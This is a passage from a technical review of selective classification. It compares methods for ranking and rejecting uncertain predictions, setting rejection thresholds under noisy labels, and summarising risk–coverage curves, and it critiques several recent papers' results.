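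Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, write that the largest class probability is the optimal score if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. This claim is too strong if "calibrated" has its usual meaning, that the model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise for every other value. In the earlier example, the predictor is right on 90% of the cleaner half and 60% of the noisier half. If it reports a confidence of 0.75 for every input, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish the two halves. The claim does hold if the probabilities are exact posteriors, which is a much stronger condition.

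### Image tests with known answers

Zhang and colleagues first built two datasets in which they knew which images were informative. One mixes pictures of clothing with uninformative handwritten digits. The other is SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the digits 0 to 4 are informative and 5 to 9 are not. In the easier version, informative images keep their correct labels and uninformative ones get random labels. In the harder version, some informative images also have wrong labels.

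Each method then scores the test images, and average precision measures the order. It is 1 if every informative image scores above every uninformative one, and roughly the share of informative images (half or somewhat more here) if the order is random. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training data | Confidence | ISA | ISA-V2 | Gambler's loss | Self-adaptive training | SelectiveNet |
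|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, random labels on 5–9, 2,285 informative images | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.856 | 0.540 | 0.909 | 0.711 |
| The same, 4,600 informative images | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.914 |
| The same, 28,400 informative images | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.914 |
| SVHN, smallest noise gap, full data | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.956 | 0.736 | 0.952 | 0.641 |
| SVHN, smallest noise gap, a quarter of the data | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.567 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
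| Digits and clothing, smallest noise gap, full data | 0.915 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.599 |
| Digits and clothing, smallest noise gap, a quarter of the data | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 0.507 |

With random labels on the uninformative images, ISA leads confidence by 0.020 on the smallest SVHN set and by 0.002 on the largest. On digits and clothing, ISA and confidence both score 1.000 at every size. The gambler's loss does no better than chance on the smallest set, but doubling the informative images raises its score to 0.979, almost level with ISA. It apparently needed more data or a different payoff to work.

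The paper lists its smallest noise gap as 0.1, which appears to mean that 30% of the informative labels and 60% of the uninformative ones are wrong. In a ten-class version of the model, these rates would give a gap of about 0.17, so the 0.1 figure is doubtful. At this setting, plain confidence beats ISA on the full SVHN data, 0.955 to 0.931. ISA-V2, which uses a shared network and focal loss, ties with plain confidence. ISA's runs varied by about 0.021, so even the difference between ISA and confidence is uncertain.

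ISA beats confidence by a large margin only on digits and clothing, where it ranks the images perfectly and confidence scores 0.866. This is probably because the selector's task is simple there. Digits look nothing like clothing, so the selector can pool the mistakes on all the digits and learn one rule that rejects them. On SVHN, it has to recognize the digit to decide whether to reject it, which is the same problem the predictor has to solve.

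Some of the competing methods' results are strange. With random labels on the digits and a quarter of the data, self-adaptive training scores between 0.333 and 0.413 on digits and clothing. A completely reversed ranking would score about 0.31, so the method separated the two groups fairly well but ranked the digits above the clothing. That may be due to a fault in how the comparison used the extra output, and the result is little evidence of how well the method could reject.

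A second test measured selective risk at 50% coverage, which matches the true share of informative images. ISA had a lower risk than confidence in 11 of 12 settings. The largest reduction, from 0.416 to 0.365, was on a quarter of SVHN with 20% and 70% wrong labels. The exception was the hardest SVHN setting with a quarter of the data, where the risk was 0.554 for ISA and 0.526 for confidence.

These gains are smaller than one might expect from the ranking results. On a quarter of the digits and clothing, ISA's perfect ranking lowered the risk only from 0.469 to 0.446. Since the test labels seem to be as noisy as the training labels, the lowest possible risk there is about 0.30. The remaining 0.146 must come from the predictor, which still misclassifies clothing after the selector has found all of it.

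In the hardest setting on a quarter of SVHN, learning from mistakes beat confidence only after several additions to the plain algorithm. Confidence had an average precision of 0.883, while the plain algorithm had 0.778, with a spread of 0.131 between runs. Averaging the case weights gave 0.763, averaging the right-or-wrong marks as well gave 0.850, and the further changes in ISA-V2 gave 0.906.

### Volatility, ultrasound and loans

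On real data nobody knows which inputs are informative, so Zhang and colleagues compared selective risk at fixed coverages. They used three datasets:

- The volatility data cover 31 stock indices, and the task is to predict whether tomorrow's volatility will be higher than today's. There are two input features, 143,784 training records and 9,525 test records.
- The ultrasound data are 780 breast images labelled benign, malignant or healthy, with 156 of them for testing.
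- The loan data come from Lending Club, a company that matched borrowers with investors. The labels are fully paid, charged off and late, and the test set has 264,524 loans.

The figures are averages over six training runs:

| Data | Coverage | Confidence | ISA | ISA-V2 | Self-adaptive training | Gambler's loss | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 10% | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.168 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
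| | 20% | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.198 |
| | 50% | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.290 | 0.327 | 0.316 |
| Ultrasound | 10% | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.156 | 0.396 |
| | 20% | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.422 |
| | 50% | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.135 | 0.184 | 0.432 |
| Loans | 10% | 0.204 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.284 | 0.419 | 0.370 |
| | 20% | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.265 | 0.419 | 0.393 |
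| | 50% | 0.312 | 0.333 | 0.362 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.421 |

Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage for ISA only at low coverage, and the table supports this. At 50% coverage, confidence beats ISA on all three datasets.

The volatility results are close at every coverage, as expected. With two features and 143,784 records, a network has little room to memorize, so its confidence should be near the posterior. The variation between the six runs understates the uncertainty because it comes only from retraining, not from new test data. The 31 indices also tend to move together, so the 9,525 records carry much less information than 9,525 independent outcomes would.

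The ultrasound differences come from only a few images. At 10% coverage, each run includes predictions for about 16 images, or 96 over six runs. A risk of 0.010 is one error in those 96, and the 0.026 for plain confidence is two or three. ISA-V2's lead at 50% coverage is about two errors per run.

On the loans, the gain at 10% coverage is large, and the test set is big enough to take it seriously. The ordinary classifier was also wrong on 83% of the roughly 265 loans where it was most confident, compared with 6% for the loans that ISA ranked highest. Memorization could produce this failure, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

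But the error rates on the loan data look too high overall. About 78% of the loans in the dataset were fully paid. If the test set has the same mix, always predicting "fully paid" gives an error rate of about 0.22 at full coverage. The ordinary network's error rate is 0.392, and even at 50% coverage, confidence, ISA and self-adaptive training are all above 0.22. Either the test set has a different mix or the networks fit the data poorly.

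Self-adaptive training has the lowest risk at 50% coverage, 0.241 against 0.333 for ISA. Its risk then stays near 0.23 up to full coverage, so it is higher on the loans the method ranks first than on all loans together. Always answering "fully paid" would give a similar risk, so the advantage over ISA may come from a better predictor or from one that nearly always gives that answer.

ISA trains its own predictor as well as a selector, so all these comparisons mix the effects of both. Ranking ISA's predictions by its predictor's confidence would have separated them, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this.

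### How much a better ranking could gain

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an oracle that accepts all of the classifier's correct answers before any wrong ones. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the oracle's accuracy is 100% up to coverage $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The *selective-classification gap* $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ minus the classifier's.

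Let $A_c$ be the inputs that the selector accepts and $A_c^*$ the equally large group with the highest $q$. The proof starts by splitting the gap into two parts:

$$\Delta(c)=\underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c)-E\big[q(X)\mid A_c^*\big]}_{\text{the same for every selector}}+\underbrace{E\big[q(X)\mid A_c^*\big]-E\big[q(X)\mid A_c\big]}_{\text{ranking error}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy. In the example with noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, the predictor is right 75% of the time, so at 50% coverage the oracle has an accuracy of 100%. The best real selector accepts the cleaner half and reaches 90%. A selector that accepts inputs at random stays at 75%. Its gap is 0.25, of which 0.15 is ranking error that a better score could remove. The other 0.10 exists because the oracle knows how each random outcome will turn out, and no score computed from the input can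 know that.

Rabanser and Papernot's full bound has five terms: the ranking error, inherent noise (the average noise rate of the accepted inputs), model limits, a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and a remainder for optimization and shift. They call this an error budget, but the terms overlap, so it works better as a list of things to check than as an exact breakdown of the gap. A bad ranking that lets in noisy inputs also raises the noise term. For the random selector above, the noise term is 0.25 and the ranking error is 0.15, which add up to 0.40, although the gap is only 0.25.

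A small experiment by Rabanser and Papernot gives a sense of how much noise could matter. They had the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google language model, answer the multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark. Averaged over all coverages, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. But they sorted the questions by how well humans and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably includes some hard questions that have a clear answer.

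### Why rescaling doesn't help

Engineers often correct an overconfident network by rescaling its confidence on held-out data. Suppose three inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and the correction changes them to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. The new numbers may be much better probabilities, but a selector that can accept two of the three inputs still accepts the same two, so its selective risk at that coverage can't change. The same is true of any correction that keeps the confidences in the same order. Such a correction can change which inputs pass a fixed threshold such as Chow's $1-d$.

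The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This never changes how inputs rank by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are three. Rabanser and Papernot show this with raw scores of $(-2,-3,-3)$ for one input and $(0,-0.1,-3)$ for another. At $T=1$ the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks first.

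A pair changes places whenever its two confidence curves cross between the old temperature and the new one. Their argument that such swaps are extremely rare, because two curves meet only at isolated temperatures, is therefore unconvincing. The measurements are better evidence, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives them for CIFAR-100. The gap is averaged over all coverages, and the calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

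| Network | Measure | Confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

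For the small network, temperature scaling removes nearly all of the calibration error but does not change the gap. Replacing it with a ResNet-18 shrinks the gap far more than any change of score does. Some corrections can do harm. For example, histogram binning gives all confidences within an interval the same value, so their order is lost.

### Scores that change the order

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and its confidence comes from their averaged probabilities. This should help especially with memorized coin tosses. Suppose that on a new uninformative input, three networks give 0.95 to "positive" and two give 0.95 to "negative". The average for "positive" is $(3\times0.95+2\times0.05)/5=0.59$. On an informative input, all five give 0.95 to the same label, so the average stays at 0.95. Any single network would be equally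 confident on both inputs.

Training and running several networks is expensive. Rabanser's alternative uses copies of a single network saved during training, called checkpoints. Let $a_t(x)$ be 1 if checkpoint $t$ gives $x$ a different label from the final network, and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac tT\Big)^k a_t(x),$$

and the model rejects inputs with a high score. With 50 checkpoints and $k=2$, a disagreement at checkpoint 5 adds 0.01 and one at checkpoint 45 adds 0.81. Late disagreements count for more because a network usually settles early on the inputs it gets right. When similar inputs have conflicting labels, successive batches of training data keep pulling the prediction back and forth.

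Rabanser compared these scores using networks with the same accuracy at full coverage, so the differences come from the ranking. The table gives the accuracy on accepted images in percent:

| Data and coverage | Confidence | Self-adaptive training | Checkpoints | Ensemble of ten | Ensemble with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100% | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 82.1 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
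| CIFAR-100, 50% | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

In the CIFAR-10 rows, the accuracy of plain confidence barely changes between 50% and 10% coverage, because some of the errors are among the most confident predictions. The checkpoints do about as well as ten networks with only one training run, although each new input still has to pass through every saved copy. Ten copies were enough when the model had to answer at least half of the inputs, and 25 to 50 worked better over the full range of coverage.

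Neither CIFAR dataset has many uninformative inputs, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test ensembles or checkpoints, so we can only guess how well either method works on mostly random data. The checkpoint score can also fail on such data. If the labels of some group split 60 to 40 and the network has learned this well, it may predict the more likely label at every checkpoint. The score is then zero and the model accepts the whole group, although its confidence of 0.6 was a clear reason to reject. An ensemble's averaged probabilities keep that information, which is a reason to prefer an ensemble when outcomes are random.

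### Comparisons from 2026

Specialized scores have not done well in recent benchmarks. *probly* (2026) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found a single ordinary network "highly competitive" at selective prediction. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output how much evidence it has for each class, did worse than that network throughout.

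*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) tests this more directly by taking networks trained with the gambler's loss or as a SelectiveNet and ranking their predictions both by the network's own rejection score and by its confidence. The gambler's loss did much worse with its own score than with confidence. Rabanser also used the classifier's confidence to score self-adaptive training, following work by Feng and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues ranked the gambler's loss, SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training by their extra outputs, so part of ISA's lead over them may come from that choice. The SYNC paper's own method uses confidence to guide the selection head during training, and it improves on SelectiveNet most at low coverage.

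A learned selector did win clearly in *SAFE-MR* (2026), which detects rumours in posts that combine several kinds of content, such as text and images. These are its error rates on the accepted posts:

| Score | Average over all coverages | At 80% coverage | At 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.105 | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 0.105 | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Learned selector | 0.095 | 11.5% | 7.5% |

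Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.050 but changed none of these numbers. The paper's full method, which also estimates whether there is enough evidence about a post, lowered the average to 0.075 and the error at 80% coverage to 8.5%. Its advantage seems to come from this estimate, since a classifier can be very sure about a post because of its wording even when there is hardly any evidence to check it against.

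### When a separate selector is worth training

Rabanser and Papernot describe a fairly cheap way to find out. Hold back some labelled data, run the finished classifier on it, and train a small second model to predict which answers are wrong. The second model sees the classifier's internal features as well as its output. Let $w$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $s$ the classifier's confidence and $\hat w$ the second model's estimate of the chance of an error. On new data, its advantage is

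$$E\big[(w-(1-s))^2\big]-E\big[(w-\hat w)^2\big].$$

If no second model can get a positive advantage, the confidence already contains the information in the features about the classifier's mistakes. A second model that does get one may be the selector to use. It also learns from cases the classifier hasn't trained on, so labels the classifier has memorized can't distort its training as they can distort that of ISA's selector.

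They tested this with a ResNet-18, holding back a fifth of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the second model gained little over any of the scores. On CIFAR-100, it gained much more over plain and temperature-scaled confidence, but little over self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other scores. The plots show how much the advantage changed after the first pass through the data, so a flat line doesn't prove that the advantage was zero.

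A positive advantage can also arise just because the confidence is on the wrong scale, which temperature scaling would fix with much less effort. It is therefore safer to rescale first and then compare selective risk at the coverage the application needs. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{advantage}}$, but their proof drops a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the coverage. At 10% coverage the bound should be ten times as large, which makes it nearly useless for problems where most inputs should be rejected.

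For models that write captions, plain confidence is a poor baseline. Such a model chooses from an unlimited set of sentences, and many different captions can be right, so the probability of one sentence is a poor guide to whether it fits the image. Sarkar and colleagues add a separate model that places images and texts in a common space and measures how close the caption is to the image. To make this measure more stable, they average over similar examples from a stored collection and compare the caption with plausible wrong ones. The captioning model, which may belong to another company, does not need retraining.

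For an ordinary classifier, a separate selector looks most promising when the uninformative inputs form a group that is easier to recognize than the labels, as with the digits among the clothing. It is also more likely to help if it receives information the classifier lacks, such as which medical tests a patient has had. Confidence is probably enough when there is plenty of data and few features, as in the volatility test. If the problem is memorization, an ensemble is a sensible next step because it needs no estimate of the noise rates and no record of past mistakes.

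## Setting and checking the threshold when labels are noisy

Confidence scores and learned selectors both rank inputs, but someone still has to set the threshold for answering. This requires labels both to choose the threshold and to check the error rate on the inputs that pass it. Errors in recorded labels can distort both steps even when they do no lasting harm to the predictor.

### How flipped labels move Chow's threshold

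Suppose there are two labels and recording errors flip each with the same probability $r$, which is below one half. Let $m$ be the probability of the likeliest correct label at some input. The records show that label if it is correct and stays unflipped, or if the other label is correct and flips. Its probability in the records is therefore

$$(1-r)m+r(1-m)=(1-2r)m+r.$$

A model that fits the records perfectly and then applies Chow's rule makes a prediction only when this number is at least $1-d$. In terms of the correct labels, it rejects whenever

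$$m<\frac{1-d-r}{1-2r}.$$

The model behaves as if the rejection cost were $(d-r)/(1-2r)$ instead of $d$. For $d=0.2$ the shift looks like this:

| Flip rate $r$ | Threshold on $m$ | Rejection cost it amounts to | Cutoff on recorded labels that restores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 |

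At a flip rate of 0.20, only inputs with completely certain labels pass, and at higher rates none do. The boundary between the two classes stays at one half. In the earlier example with noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, the model should answer inputs in the cleaner half. It stops answering them once recording errors flip more than 12.5% of the labels, which raises the average loss from 0.15 to 0.20.

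A noise-tolerant loss can still put the rejection boundary in the wrong place. Researchers who work on noisy labels can easily miss this because their definition of success covers only the predicted class. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls a loss noise-tolerant if the best classifier for the noisy labels is right as often as the best one for clean labels.

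When flip rates are unequal, a model with a reject option can stop predicting one class while still predicting the other. The diagnostic test from earlier misses 30% of sick patients and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones, so even a patient who is certainly sick tests positive with a probability of only 0.7. With $d=0.2$, a model trained on the test results needs a probability of at least 0.8 to make a prediction, so it never calls anybody sick. It still calls patients healthy if their chance of being sick is below about 0.17, so doctors would see reassuring answers but no warnings.

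When the flip rate is known, lowering the cutoff to $(1-2r)(1-d)+r$, as in the last column of the table, corrects for annotation errors. If the labels are noisy because the outcomes themselves are random, the lower cutoff lets through inputs that the model should reject.

### Learning to reject without estimating posteriors

The derivation assumes a model that learns the posterior of the recorded labels exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, avoids estimating posteriors by training one yes-or-no classifier per class to decide whether that class's probability is above $1-d$. Since $d$ is below one half, at most one class can have a probability that high. The model predicts the class whose classifier outputs yes, and rejects the input if none or several do.

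Let $g_y$ be the score for class $y$, with a positive score meaning yes, and let $\phi$ be a loss that falls as its argument grows. The loss for a case with label $y$ is

$$d\,\phi(g_y)+(1-d)\sum_{y'\neq y}\phi(-g_{y'}).$$

The loss penalizes a wrong yes more than a wrong no, so a classifier predicts yes only when the evidence is strong. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss leads to Chow's rule exactly when $\phi$ is suitable for ordinary two-class classification. This condition allows losses that can't be used to estimate a posterior, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. One drawback is that the penalty for rejecting an input is part of the training loss, so changing it requires training a new model.

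They then flipped 25% of the training labels and scored the models on correct ones. No theorem in the paper covers this case. The formula above does: with 25% flips, a model that learns the records perfectly should reject everything at any cost up to 0.25. These are the results for 10,000 sentences that the model has to sort into subjective and objective:

| Rejection cost | Hinge: rejected | Hinge: average cost | Sigmoid: rejected | Sigmoid: average cost | Cross-entropy: rejected | Cross-entropy: average cost |
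|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.200 | 23% | 0.101 | 39% | 0.143 |
| 0.30 | 77% | 0.236 | 15% | 0.117 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 0.40 | 23% | 0.150 | 8% | 0.125 | 35% | 0.210 |

As the formula implies, the hinge version rejects everything at costs up to 0.25. At higher costs, it rejects more than the formula implies. A cost of 0.35 with flipped labels should act like a cost of 0.20 with clean labels, but the hinge version rejected 41% of sentences in the first case and 19% in the second.

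The sigmoid version is the surprise. It had the lowest average cost in most of the noisy tests, and on these sentences it rejected only 19% to 34% at costs where it should have rejected everything. Its loss is symmetric, meaning that $\phi(z)+\phi(-z)$ is constant, and the paper recommends such losses for noisy labels. But symmetry doesn't remove the shift. If $\tilde p$ is the recorded probability of a class, the expected loss for its score is a constant plus

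$$\big(\tilde p-(1-d)\big)\,\phi(g).$$

With 25% flips, $\tilde p$ is never above 0.75, so at a rejection cost of 0.20 the factor in front is always negative and the best score for every input is one that firmly rejects it. The sigmoid version seems to do well because training never reaches the minimum of its loss. This is plausible because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero, which makes the gradients there very small, but the paper doesn't test it. It would be risky to rely on this with a larger model or a longer training run.

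Noisy training labels can make a model reject nearly every input, but they can also make it reject almost none. On a human-activity dataset with flipped labels, the network trained with cross-entropy rejected fewer than 1% of inputs and got 23% to 27% of its answers wrong, compared with under 2% when the labels were clean. It had probably memorized the flipped labels. The formula describes only a model that has learned the probabilities of the recorded labels well.

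### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A safer procedure sets the threshold on a calibration set. The user picks a target error rate $\alpha$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the answered calibration cases and the errors among them, then computes the highest true error rate still compatible with those counts. This is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most $\alpha$, the procedure keeps one that lets the model answer the most inputs.

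With a target of 10% and $\delta=0.05$, a threshold passes if the model answers 29 calibration cases without an error, or 46 cases with one error. A target of 1% takes 299 cases without an error. In a well-known version called selection with guaranteed risk control, the true selective risk is at most the target $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set (*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, 2025). This guarantee requires new inputs and labels to come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

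A stricter threshold can raise the error rate, because the inputs it removes may be ones the model gets right. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with this by scoring each answered case. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate, an error adds $1-\alpha$, a correct answer subtracts $\alpha$, and the expected total must not be positive. At a target of 10%, nine correct answers offset one error. The paper derives a guarantee by bounding how much the chosen threshold can depend on any single calibration case.

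Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried such thresholds on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, with a 10% target and $\delta=0.05$, and repeated the split 500 times. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, was wrong on 12.6% of the questions when it answered all of them. With a single threshold, it answered 84.9% of the questions and was wrong on 7.0% of those.

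The error rate still exceeded the target in 11% of the splits, more than twice the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds and kept the most inclusive one that passed, without correcting for the number of attempts. This is a likelier cause than the one they give, a small calibration set that makes the bound loose, because a loose bound should make violations rarer. They also checked for violations on about 586 test questions, where chance alone can produce a measured error rate above 10% when the true rate is 8%.

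The guarantee holds on average over all answered inputs. In the same paper, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated violations, but Qwen then answered only 47.8% of the questions. A single threshold adjusted to answer the same share protected the hard questions about equally well, so most of the extra protection came from answering fewer questions.

### Noisy calibration labels

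Salem and colleagues also flipped some of the calibration labels at random. They appear to have tested the single-threshold method, because their results without flips match the results for that method.

| Calibration labels flipped | Questions answered | Errors among them | Splits above the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
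| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

When 10% of the labels are flipped, the share of questions answered falls from 0.849 to 0.085, even though the model is exactly as good as before. A group of questions that the model answers perfectly now shows about 10% errors, and the bound on that group has to come out below 10%, so the group can pass only by chance. The same collapse happens in Chow's rule when $r$ reaches $d$. With two labels the formula is also the same, so a target of $\alpha$ on noisy labels amounts to a target of $(\alpha-r)/(1-2r)$ on correct ones.

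Salem and colleagues call this "a highly desirable property" because the system becomes more cautious, not less safe. That is fair, but a system that answers only one question in twelve is not very useful. If the flips are random and their rate $r$ is known, one can instead aim for an error rate of $r+(1-2r)\alpha$ on the noisy labels, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate on the true labels. For two labels, 10% flips and a 10% target, that is 18%.

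Similar corrections exist for *conformal prediction*, a method that never rejects an input but returns a set of labels large enough to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows that knowing the noise level is enough to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given, provided the corruption doesn't depend on the input once the true label is fixed. The noise level is rarely known, but *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) treats a case in which it is, because people scramble their own data at a preset rate before sharing it.

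Conformal prediction also gives the best evidence on whether uncorrected noise is safe. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority vote on about 5% of the images, and aimed for prediction sets that would contain the correct label 90% of the time. The sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, so the noise made them larger than necessary.

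In a simulation with ten classes and 5% of labels corrupted, uniform flips again raised the figure to around 94%. It fell below 90% when the corruption instead relabelled cases of the rarest class as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that such errors are not unusual in medicine, where an annotator may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise finds that noise can raise or lower the result, depending on how the labels are corrupted.

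For rejection, it is easy to see where the line falls. Among the answered inputs, let $e$ be the true error rate, $a$ the probability that the records make a right answer look wrong, and $b$ the probability that they make a wrong answer look right. The measured error rate is

$$e(1-b)+(1-e)a,$$

which is too low whenever $e\,b>(1-e)\,a$. Random flips between two labels have $a=b$, so they err on the safe side as long as the model is right more than half the time. The danger comes when annotators and model make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and wrongly calls 100 sick patients healthy. If annotators missed 60 of those patients too and made no other errors, the measured error rate is 4% and the true one is 10%. The threshold then passes a 6% target.

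This is most likely when the same annotators labeled the training and calibration data, or when another model with similar weaknesses labeled the calibration data. Salem and colleagues tested only random flips, so their reassuring result doesn't extend to this case.

### The risk–coverage curve and its summary scores

A single threshold gives one point on the trade-off between selective risk and coverage. The *risk–coverage curve* shows the whole trade-off by plotting the selective risk at each coverage as the model accepts inputs from most to least confident. When an application fixes the coverage or the penalty for rejecting an input, the relevant result is the curve's value at the corresponding point. Researchers comparing methods without a particular application in mind tend to reduce the curve to one number.

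AURC is the area under the curve, or the selective risk averaged over all coverages. AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong:

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(c)\,dc,\qquad \text{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc,$$

where $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$. The quantity $c\,R(c)$ is what Chow called the error rate in 1970.

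AURC penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than AUGRC does. Kuboyama (2026) shows in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that with $n$ test inputs, an error at position $i$ in the ranking, counting from zero, adds $(n-i-\tfrac12)/n^2$ to AUGRC. Among 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident one counts about twice as much as an error in the middle. In AURC it counts about 11 times as much, because it dominates the selective risk at every low coverage.

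For the example with noise rates of 0.10 and 0.40, three ways of ordering the inputs give:

| Order in which the model accepts inputs | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| cleaner half first | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| all correct answers first | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The last row is the oracle from earlier, which no selector can match. The middle row shows the best result a selector can achieve, so a score of 0.146 is perfect here, even though it looks far from the minimum.

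The same problem affects the accuracy ceiling that Rabanser and Papernot use as their benchmark. Suppose half of the inputs have coin-toss labels and the other half have certain labels. The best predictor is right on 75% of all inputs. At 75% coverage, the best selector accepts all the inputs with certain labels and half of the rest. Out of 100 inputs, it accepts 75, and the predictor is right on $50+12.5=62.5$ of them, which gives an accuracy of $62.5/75=83.3\%$. The "perfect ranking" bound is 100%, because the coverage doesn't exceed the predictor's overall accuracy.

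Rabanser and Papernot describe the bound in words as the accuracy on the inputs with the highest probability of a correct answer, which here would be 83.3%. Their formula matches this description only if every such probability is 0 or 1, and they state that it assumes no Bayes noise. That assumption is far from true in problems full of uninformative inputs, where closing the remaining 16.7 points would require predicting coin tosses.

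### Errors in the test labels

The earlier formula for the overall error rate also holds at every coverage, so uniform flips in the test labels turn a true selective risk $R$ into $r+(1-2r)R$ on average. With 10% flips, true risks of 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.14 and 0.18. The better selector still looks better, but the difference shrinks, so it takes more test cases to detect. The measured risk also stops falling near 0.10 however good the selector is, and one could mistake this for confident errors by the model. AURC becomes $r+(1-2r)\,\text{AURC}$ and AUGRC becomes $r/2+(1-2r)\,\text{AUGRC}$, so anyone who knows $r$ can recover the true values of both.

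Real labeling errors are probably not uniform. Einbinder and colleagues' network matched the majority label on 93% of images and one person's label on 90%. If that person's mistakes, on about 5% of the images, were independent of the network's, the network should have matched that person's labels on between 88% and 89%. The difference is small and the figures are rounded, but it fits the idea that people and models struggle with the same images. When the selector rejects those images, their wrong labels hardly affect the risk at low coverage. A few wrong labels among the most confident answers distort the results far more, especially AURC.

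The obvious remedy is to have experts check some of the test labels. To compare two classifiers by accuracy, they only need to check the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Comparing models for selective prediction can also require checking inputs on which the predictions agree. Suppose two models both predict "negative" for the same two inputs but accept them in opposite orders. If one of the inputs is positive, the model that accepted it first has the worse AUGRC.

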